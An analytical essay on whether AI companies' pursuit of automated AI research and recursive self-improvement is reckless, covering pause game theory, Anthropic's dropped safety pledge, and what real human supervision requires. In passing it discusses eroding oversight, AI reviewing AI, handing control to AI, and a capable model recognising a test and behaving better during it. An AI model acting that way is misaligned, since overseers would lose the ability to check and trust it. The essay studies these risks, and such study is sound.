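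The companies' staff provide some further evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter supporting the ability to limit the pace of AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Signing a letter takes less commitment than resigning, but with that many signatures, it is hard to believe that the worry is only marketing.

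### Recklessness

The accusations of insincerity and recklessness rest on opposite assumptions about whether an AI company believes its own warning, though they are often lumped together as one complaint. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason, so anyone who accuses Anthropic of recklessness has to accept that it believes its warning. A critic who thinks Anthropic made the danger up must accuse it of something else, such as dishonesty, or perhaps negligence if the danger turns out to be real.

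The reactions to Anthropic's June post show how far apart the versions of the charge can be. Marcus told his readers they didn't need to panic yet. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, took Anthropic at its word. In the institute's *Statement* (2026) on the post, he said that we are "approaching a runaway to superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. He also welcomed what he saw as the companies' recognition that some kinds of development must pause or slow down.

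Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk, go further than most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development worldwide. Their case rests on how difficult they think alignment is, so it doesn't depend on whether companies' warnings are sincere. If they are right, it's hard to imagine a sufficient justification in step (4), because the people who were supposed to benefit would be dead.

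A person can want a prohibition without being nearly so certain. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, first published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Hinton and fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, whose politics are very different. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them.

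The signatories' conditions give a fairly clear idea of what would satisfy step (4). Scientific consensus addresses the size of the risk, and public buy-in addresses consent, which the surgeon has and the AI companies lack. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* cites a Future of Life Institute survey which found that only 5% of Americans support unregulated development of AI. This shows that the public wants some rules, but not that people would oppose automated AI research under good ones.

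Some signatories rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. One, quoted in The Daily Beast, said that the proposal only asks for proper safeguards on something that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". This argument is persuasive only if the developers mean what they say. If Marcus or Sacks convinced the public that the warnings were a sales technique, this signatory would need other support, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments.

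ControlAI tries to make both accusations. It thinks that RSI is dangerous, that the companies are pursuing it at full speed, and that their talk of slowing down is public relations. These views are consistent, because ControlAI doubts that the companies are willing to stop, not that they are afraid. But it also quotes their leaders as evidence of the danger, including a warning from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that allowing RSI would be the "ultimate risk". ControlAI might say that we should believe people's confessions more readily than their promises. That is usually sensible, but less so if the confessions are also good for business, as the companies' other critics claim.

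The Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence but doesn't mention automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, thinks that a reasonable version of the ban wouldn't substantially affect AI development as a whole. He reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. A coding assistant would be allowed on that reading, but an automated AI researcher might not be, depending on how likely it was to start a runaway process. The Future of Life Institute has since addressed the research directly, when its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called on 28 September 2026 for pressure on AI companies to limit their use of RSI immediately.

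The companies mostly answer the accusation of recklessness by disputing step (4). When Anthropic dropped its promise about training in February 2026, Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Nolan reports. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. On a forum copy of Anthropic's post, one reader asked which less cautious developers the company meant. OpenAI argues that people will need powerful AI for defence and that automated research can make AI safer.

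OpenAI can also object to how the argument connects steps (1) and (2). It says it is working towards an automated researcher under human supervision, but its most serious doubts about safety concern full RSI. ControlAI assumes the two are the same when it describes OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher as a plan for recursive self-improvement.

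## Whether the goal and the danger are the same thing

A company can agree that AI that builds its successors without people would be dangerous, and still say that it is building something else. OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". If that is a different project from full recursive self-improvement, the company can pursue one and warn about the other, much as an airline can want better autopilots and still refuse to fly without pilots. But OpenAI's description would also fit a system that can work without supervision.

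Anthropic takes a similar position in the filing for its share offering, which it published on 26 October 2026 and then amended, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in an amended version that it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to create successive frontier models fully autonomously, "without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process". It is considering a change to its safety policy to preserve human control over that work. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so the statement probably counts for more than a blog post, though it is an expectation and not a promise. On the natural reading, it covers only a process that people neither oversee nor understand, so it leaves open whether Anthropic expects to be able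 to do this safely if people oversee the process without understanding it.

Anthropic also told investors that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing as putting "closing the loop" at the core of the business plan, and he equates the phrase with recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic had used the phrase to describe a future in which agents build and train models themselves. If it means the same thing in the filing, Anthropic's business depends on a process that the company doesn't expect to be safe without people. The business plan is consistent with that expectation only if people can keep a meaningful role inside a closed loop.

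### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives the fullest version of this defence in "Iron Makes Iron" (November 2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He writes the newsletter in a personal capacity, but OpenAI would benefit if people accepted his argument.

Ball calls it weak recursion when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion happens when a technology can autonomously plan and develop its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since parents don't design better brains for their children.

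Ball opposes unsupervised strong recursion as plainly as most critics do. He wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact" and supports laws to enforce this worldwide. But he doesn't think the risks of weak recursion justify a ban on using AI to improve AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying, working from objectives that managers had set. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

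The present evidence fits Ball's account quite well, but his examples fit OpenAI's goal less well. Iron takes no part in deciding what a smith makes from it, whereas an automated researcher would do much of the designing. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki envisions "a whole research lab in a data center". If a manager asked such a lab for a better model and it did everything else, a person would technically have specified the task, but only in a single sentence. In his definitions, Ball doesn't specify how much of the plan a person must supply for recursion to count as weak rather than strong.

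Limits on computing power don't separate weak recursion from full RSI either. Ball describes weak recursion as limited by the capital its builders can raise, but Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to set the pace of full RSI too.

Weak recursion can also be dangerous. Ball grants that it could make capabilities rise faster than ever over the next year or so, and make the best systems significantly riskier in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warned investors that using AI to speed up its research may improve its models' capabilities faster than the company can develop and test safety measures. That could happen even if people directed every project. So even if the distinction holds, OpenAI's goal still carries some of the danger.

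### What a supervisor has to do

In Anthropic's picture of full RSI, people still oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab", so having supervisors isn't enough to make OpenAI's goal safe. It also matters what they do, and real supervision seems to require at least that a person choose the question, understand the result, and have the ability and time to refuse it.

A researcher who directs four agents at once, the minimum for what OpenAI calls a highly concurrent workflow, decides what each agent should work on and steps in when one goes wrong. This seems to matter, since in OpenAI's data more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

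This figure doesn't measure safety. It covers only tasks that succeeded, and someone who rescues a stalled experiment may never ask whether the experiment was wise. For a year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be checking it less carefully, and we can't tell which from the rate of intervention alone.

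A person overseeing AI agents has little time to check their work. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to every human workday, someone who spent the whole day checking on agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's running time. With four agents running all day, she would have 15 minutes for each hour.

Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude did in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. In April 2026 Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years. At ten minutes each, reading all the fixes would take more than three working weeks. The engineer might reasonably have skipped most of that reading, because errors are easy to count and they fell by a factor of a thousand. A good measurement can replace some of the need to understand the work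 when success is easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure whether a new model has acceptable values.

Understanding can also fade gradually. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, agents fix research infrastructure problems so well that fewer researchers ask colleagues for help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This may leave fewer people with a working knowledge of the systems they supervise.

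Anthropic's staff can no longer comfortably review all the code that Claude helps them produce, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. This is useful, but it means AI is checking AI's work. Anthropic accurately calls human review a "bottleneck", but people who have enough time to reject a change will always seem slow compared with a machine, so a company trying to remove bottlenecks could end up removing human oversight.

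A project can also count as supervised when people choose the question and do little else. In one Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it doesn't prove that agents can run research without people.

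Anthropic said in its filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. This figure measures only how much of the code Claude wrote, so we can't tell from it whether the supervisors understood the results or ever rejected any.

OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write is similarly limited, because the share is measured in text and plans are short. A plan that commits a team to a month of experiments can be a single sentence.

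Still, the researcher with four agents is really supervising them, because she knows roughly what she asked for, can test much of their work, and can discard it without losing much.

Suppose AI systems have designed a new model, run the experiments and written the summary, and a committee must approve the design. The test scores are excellent, but nobody at the company understands why the design works. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* raises the possibility that systems which keep rewriting their own algorithms will become "mathematically illegible" to people. This is speculative, and the article's prediction that development will take seconds instead of months ignores how long training takes. But even a legible design would leave the committee in trouble if it were longer than anyone had time to read.

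| | Researcher directing four agents | Committee approving a design nobody has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question? | Yes, and can change it along the way | Only in the broad sense of wanting a better model |
| Understands the result? | Often well enough to test it | No, and relies on scores and an AI-written summary |
| Can refuse? | Yes, at little cost | Formally, but may give up months of work and a lead over rivals |
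| Has time to refuse? | Some, though less as agents speed up | Only as much as the company allows |

The committee's main problem is that it has no specific reason to refuse. If its members can't see what might be wrong with a design, they can object only out of general unease, which will seldom outweigh excellent scores and pressure from an impatient rival.

A capable model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug can't do. This weakens any defence of the committee based on medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked and regulators rely on trials more than on a full understanding of each drug. Without further safeguards, the committee is supervising in name only. It could, for example, have people write some of the tests, keep those tests away from the AI systems, and give independent reviewers several weeks with the results.

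OpenAI's phrase "under human supervision" covers both the researcher and the committee. If its automated researcher works like the four agents, only on longer tasks, the defence is good. But if people merely approve what a data centre full of AI researchers produces, the goal is very close to what OpenAI says it doesn't know how to do safely.

### Whether there is a place to stop

Critics can object that a company which starts with the researcher will gradually move towards the committee. Anthropic itself describes the human role as "narrowing at each step". Once Claude's code is as good as a person's, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review it fast enough, they will be tempted to give the reviewing to AI too. Once Claude can run the experiments, people will only decide which ones are worth running, until Claude gets better at that as well. Each step saves time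 and adds only a little risk, so no step is an obvious place to stop.

People stay involved today largely because agents fail without them. Supervised and unsupervised research therefore differ for now, but the difference won't last if the agents keep improving. A supervisor who hardly ever needs to intervene will seem to slow the work and add nothing. At that point a company could move from a supervised researcher to an unsupervised one mostly by changing its procedures, because it would already have done the hard part, which is building a capable agent.

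The reply is that a rule can set a stopping point even where there is no natural one. Countries set a voting age, and it works tolerably well even though nobody suddenly becomes wise enough to vote on that birthday. Similarly, a rule could require a named person to write each major research question, and require people to explain a design without an AI's help before anyone trains it. It could also give the power of refusal to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and a mandatory waiting period could give that person time. Ball favours a reply of this kind, since he wants laws that keep people in practical control and wants outside evaluators to work inside the largest companies.

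The rule has to hold even when following it would hurt the company. A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, whereas a losing candidate can't lower the voting age on election night. Anthropic dropped a major commitment from its policy in February 2026. Someone also has to notice when the company reaches the line. According to UA.News, Anthropic admitted in its filing that it hadn't always spotted significant acceleration promptly. The slope objection is therefore quite strong against a company that trusts itself to stop at the right moment, and weaker against a law that outsiders can check and enforce.

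### The dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026, a broader argument began over whether AI companies intend to hand society's decisions to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an Anthropic product slide, several years old, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Her report is decent evidence that some employees hold this view, but the old slide is poor evidence of the company's current plans.

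Amodei's earlier remarks are mixed. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, which Mills cites, he favoured letting AI take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, though he thought society would need time to adapt. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become the lead scientists and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". He may not have been recommending this, but it would reverse the roles of humans and AI in supervised research. Mills notes that Amodei has also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

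On 25 November Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he said the article confused AI that governs with AI that does particular tasks, such as "driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that an Axios spokesperson said the outlet stood by its reporting.

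Amodei's distinction works well for cars but much less well for AI research. Much of AI research is writing software, which he is often happy to automate, but this software could determine how much control people keep over everything else. He seems to recognise this, because he treats recursive self-improvement separately. In his post he said that "we may want limits" on it and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times notes that he didn't say where those limits should be.

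People who favour handing more decisions to AI often argue from self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars drive more safely than people, people should mostly stop driving. This is a good argument about cars because crashes are common enough to count and each one harms few people. But nobody can build a million successor models and count the misaligned ones, and a single misaligned successor might do irreversible harm.

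Amodei's rivals quickly rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" one. Altman said that asking people to give up all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused unnamed AI chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a point about OpenAI, which also plans to automate much of its research. Castro, too, suspects that the companies differ less in practice than in rhetoric.

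Ball calls the belief in a coming handover a "silent consensus", and told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, though "people don't always think it's good". Someone who expects a handover may dread it. A company can also cause one without planning to, if it keeps delegating decisions because the AI decides faster or better.

That possibility worries Mowshowitz more than any secret plan. He thinks "The Plan is No Plan", and doesn't accept that Anthropic intends a handover. In a later post he adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", because strong forces will push towards a handover and, once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He opposes a handover, and concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

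## The argument that stopping alone would achieve little

A company can admit that automating AI research is dangerous and still say that stopping would do no good, because others would carry on and might be less careful. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If one company stops automating its research, its rivals will carry on.
2. A company that stops falls behind and loses its influence over how AI develops.
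3. The outcome is safer with a careful company at the frontier.
4. So a careful company should carry on until its rivals stop too.

Pachocki relies on (2) when he says that OpenAI focuses on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". OpenAI reasoned the same way around 2017, when it sought much more computing power than it had planned because it believed it could not otherwise "influence the impacts of AGI". Anthropic relies more on (1). It says a single company could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks the world needs.

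"Someone else will do it anyway" is usually a poor excuse. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to an obviously murderous customer can't defend himself by saying that another shop would have sold it. He would also have to claim that selling it himself makes the murder less likely. The companies make a similar claim in (3), so their defence depends heavily on whether (3) is true.

Even if every premise holds, the argument justifies only keeping up with competitors, so it gives a company that is well ahead no reason to go as fast as it can.

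### Two games

Whether it is pointless to stop alone depends partly on what each company would do if it knew that the others had stopped. Suppose there are two companies, each of which can pause or race, and that the payoffs to a company (invented numbers, where higher is better) are:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | 4 | 1 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

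Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. Each company does best if both pause, and worst if it pauses while the other races.

If the other company pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above one half. If each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will pause, pausing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. Both then race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had paused.

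The result depends heavily on how bad it is to pause alone. If pausing alone were worth 0 instead of 1, a company would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before doing so itself. If it were worth 2, no worse than a race, pausing would never be the worse choice. Much of the disagreement about (2) and (3) is about this number.

If racing while the other company pauses is instead worth 5, perhaps because the winner can dominate the market, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than pausing whatever p is, so both companies race even if each is certain that the other will pause.

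Anthropic's offer to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same assumes that Anthropic, at least, is in a stag hunt, where it would prefer to pause if they did. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would treat their pause as a chance to win by continuing.

Verification matters in a stag hunt because companies that all want to pause may still race out of distrust. If inspections raised p, the chance that the rival pauses, from 40% to 90%, pausing would be worth 3.7 and racing 2.9. Having more companies makes trust harder. If a company has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only about 41%.

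But if every company were in a stag hunt, stopping alone could achieve a lot. A rival that knew for certain that Anthropic had paused would get 4 by pausing and only 3 by racing, so it would pause too. Anthropic's claim that stopping alone achieves little therefore makes most sense if at least one rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, or wouldn't believe that Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic does seem to think some developers are like this, since it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

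These positions are consistent, because the companies may have different payoffs. A cautious company whose rival will race regardless should race too, since 2 is better than 1. Inspections would have to come with consequences, because this rival would race even if it were watched. Suppose the cautious company resumes racing once it catches the rival cheating, which reduces the rival's payoff from 5 to 2. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average, so pausing honestly, which is worth 4, is better when d is above one third. The real threshold would be higher, because this ignores any lead the rival gains before it is caught.

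### What rivals would do

Some of a company's rivals would almost certainly carry on if it stopped, at least for a while. Google's leaders talk about RSI with some enthusiasm. But rivals might progress more slowly, because a leader's progress can speed up the companies behind it. They can copy the methods it publishes, and they can train their own models on the outputs of its models, which is called distillation. Pachocki mentions in a footnote that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users partly to prevent distillation, though mainly to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring.

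Rivals can also steal a leading developer's breakthroughs. In the post announcing the latest overhaul of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the think tank RAND on the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND says this level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A leading developer therefore can't promise to keep a breakthrough from less careful rivals.

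If the leading company stopped, its followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat, though it is hard to say how much. They wouldn't stop, because they have their own researchers and computers. The effect should be larger the further ahead the leader is, so companies in the middle of the pack can best use this argument to justify carrying on.

The race may also be partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI pursues RSI because it thinks it would otherwise fall behind the frontier, but its own pursuit helps move the frontier forward. As in a stag hunt, if everyone expects the others to race, everyone races, which confirms the expectation. Pachocki calls AI's growing role in its own development "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". Yet Mowshowitz, summarizing Pachocki's essay, takes him to be saying that people can steer progress and have so far steered it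 largely towards RSI, which would make that growing role at least partly a result of choice.

A self-fulfilling belief can still be true, and a company that ignores it can still get hurt. In a country where everyone drives on the left, nobody can safely start driving on the right alone. When Sweden switched sides in 1967, everyone had to switch on the same night. This supports Anthropic's view that the companies need to coordinate. What companies say about one another also matters, because each confident prediction that the others will never stop makes the others less likely to stop. A company that wants to get out of the race should make it as easy as possible for its rivals to believe that it would pause.

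### How much lead there is to spend

A company that is ahead can pause for a while without falling behind. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, a rival four months behind has models that can manage tasks half as long, and the leader could stop for four months before the rival caught up. But automated research might let the rival catch up sooner. If it worked at twice the old pace, it would close the four-month gap in two months.

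None of the top American companies is probably far ahead of the others. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is, which suggests that it sees a competitor close behind. The American lead over Chinese companies may be longer but less secure. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States appears to be ahead of developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, mainly because American companies have more computing power. He warns that China is determined to erase this advantage, but he doesn't estimate the lead in months.

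A three-month pause shortens a company's lead in time, but a company with more computing power than its rivals still has its chips afterwards and can use them to catch up. It would lose more if the pause scared off the investors who pay for the next batch of chips.

People often confuse a company's lead over its American rivals with the American lead over China. A company that stops alone falls behind its American rivals first, and a lead over China doesn't prevent that. The lead over China does give American companies some room to slow down together. If it were six months, for example, they could all pause for three without any Chinese company overtaking them, as long as Chinese progress didn't speed up. Competition with China is therefore a good objection to a long American pause, but a much weaker objection to a short one.

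Falling behind also might not mean losing influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that responsible developers who pause while others carry on will lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible for a pause of several years, which would leave a company's models badly out of date. But a company that paused for three months would still have its researchers, its models and most of its customers.

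A pause might even increase a company's influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. If Williams and Freund are right, a company that stopped alone might start the deliberation that Anthropic says a lone pause wouldn't create. This is speculative, since governments might ignore the pause, but Anthropic's prediction is speculative too.

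Pachocki doesn't seem to think that stopping alone is always pointless. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. Both companies did stop some of their training in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the competitive argument, because a short pause after an accident sets a company back only slightly. But the argument is then about how long a company can stop without falling too far behind, not whether it can stop at all.

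### Whether a careful company makes others careful

The best evidence for (3) comes from Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic hoped it would start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Some companies also began to filter out requests for help with biological weapons, as Anthropic does. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar policies since then, and say these policies were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

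This is real influence, even if we can't know what the other companies would have done without Anthropic's example. But publishing a safety policy is easy compared with slowing down, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any rival slowed down because of its policy. It is also unclear how much of this influence depended on building frontier models, since a company somewhat behind the frontier could have published a good policy for others to copy.

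Anthropic admits that another part of its plan mostly failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, though. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

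Anthropic's rivals also influence its decisions, which has to be weighed against its influence on them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, largely because of what it expected its rivals to do.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Amodei and the company's board approved the change unanimously.

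Anthropic blamed a combination of tests too ambiguous to make a strong public case that its models were dangerous, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the possibility that one company could not build some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models. It could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

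The new policy also states that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and repeats the sentence in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). So it dropped the pledge because of a forecast. Doing so early has some merit, since a company that waited until the pledge became hard to keep would be breaking its word at the worst time. But it also means nobody found out what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the pledge and paused.

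The pledge had always been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

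The real change is therefore in what Anthropic does by default. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default matters mainly because companies often can't tell what their rivals are doing. In those cases, the new policy implies carrying on, whereas the old one implied pausing.

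Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to be more open by reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months and publishing a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. But the old policy required Anthropic to make a full case that the risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic no longer promises to do this.

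Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in the policy that it won't keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

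They make a further criticism that I think is hard to answer on Anthropic's own terms, if anything is.

If the problem is collective action, only rules that bind everyone can solve it, so Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators' help. That makes lobbying for such help one of the few useful things a worried company can do while it keeps developing AI.

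Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise does harm even when the company has strong reasons and the promise was never a hard commitment. One harm might be lost trust, which matters because companies in the stag hunt pause only if they trust one another to pause. Anthropic dropped one pledge to pause and less than four months later offered another, conditional one, so its rivals now have more reason to wonder whether it would keep its word.

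### Checking that everyone has stopped

Anthropic compares a joint pause to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. It notes that the infrastructure and trust for such arrangements took decades to build, and thinks there will not be that much time with AI.

AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. A missile silo stays in one place and has one purpose, but a data centre training a new model can look much like one running a model for customers. Both use the same chips, which a company can switch from one job to the other. Anthropic therefore thinks that a secret training run would be hard to detect, and that it would be even harder to prove nobody is conducting one.

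Automated research may be even harder to police, because much of it consists of small experiments and agents writing code. If an agreement banned only large training runs, companies could spend the pause having agents look for more efficient training methods, then use all of those methods at once when the pause ended. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit what agents may work on, and inspectors would need to see companies' internal records as well as their electricity bills.

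The supply of chips is easier to monitor. Goldstein notes that a few companies design most AI chips and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. He thinks nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring that supply chain. Counting chips would show who could train a large model, but not how anyone is using the chips they already have.

He also criticises Anthropic for never mentioning China when it discusses a pause, though Anthropic does say that the agreement would need to include developers in several countries. He thinks that a global pause is impossible without China, and that China is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American lead.

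Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each is difficult to settle. A trigger based on a model's capabilities could have the same ambiguity as Anthropic's own thresholds. Companies might wait out a pause with a fixed end date, but a pause that lasted until someone had shown that the next models were safe might never end. The adjudicator would need access to the secrets of competing companies and enough authority that the losing side would accept its decision.

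## The argument that automated research is needed for safety

A company that can't count on its rivals to stop might still hope to make AI safe in time by having AI do much of the work. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In the same paragraph, it says it expects capable, aligned AI to help defend people against dangerous AI. These arguments support different policies. The first is a reason to give alignment work to AI systems, including those that already exist, while the second is a reason to train smarter systems soon.

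### Why people might need help with alignment

The alignment argument goes roughly like this:

1. People need to solve alignment before anyone builds AI much smarter than they are.
2. Without AI's help, they probably won't solve it in time.
3. Automated researchers could speed up the work enough to change that.
4. So companies should build automated researchers and put them to work on alignment.

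Pachocki gives some support to (2). He says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he doubts that people can develop one soon without more powerful AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, add that alignment has far fewer researchers than promising research directions. Researchers who work on well-specified problems also have less time for the vaguer ones that most need human judgement.

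The argument depends heavily on the words "in time". If nobody were about to build superintelligence, people could spend fifty years on alignment. The deadline comes from the AI companies, including the ones that make this argument. They may be right that they need automated research at their current pace, but they could also slow down. Anthropic accepts this to some extent, since it wants the world to have the option of a slowdown, partly so that alignment research can keep up. A company defending (2) therefore has to add that others would keep up the pace without it, which brings back the argument about stopping alone.

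### What became of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, whose goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up this researcher's work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI reasoned that its existing alignment methods relied on human supervision, and that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

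Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team and gave it four years. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode with Leike, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Much of the difficulty is in making the first such researcher trustworthy, because people would have to align it without its help.

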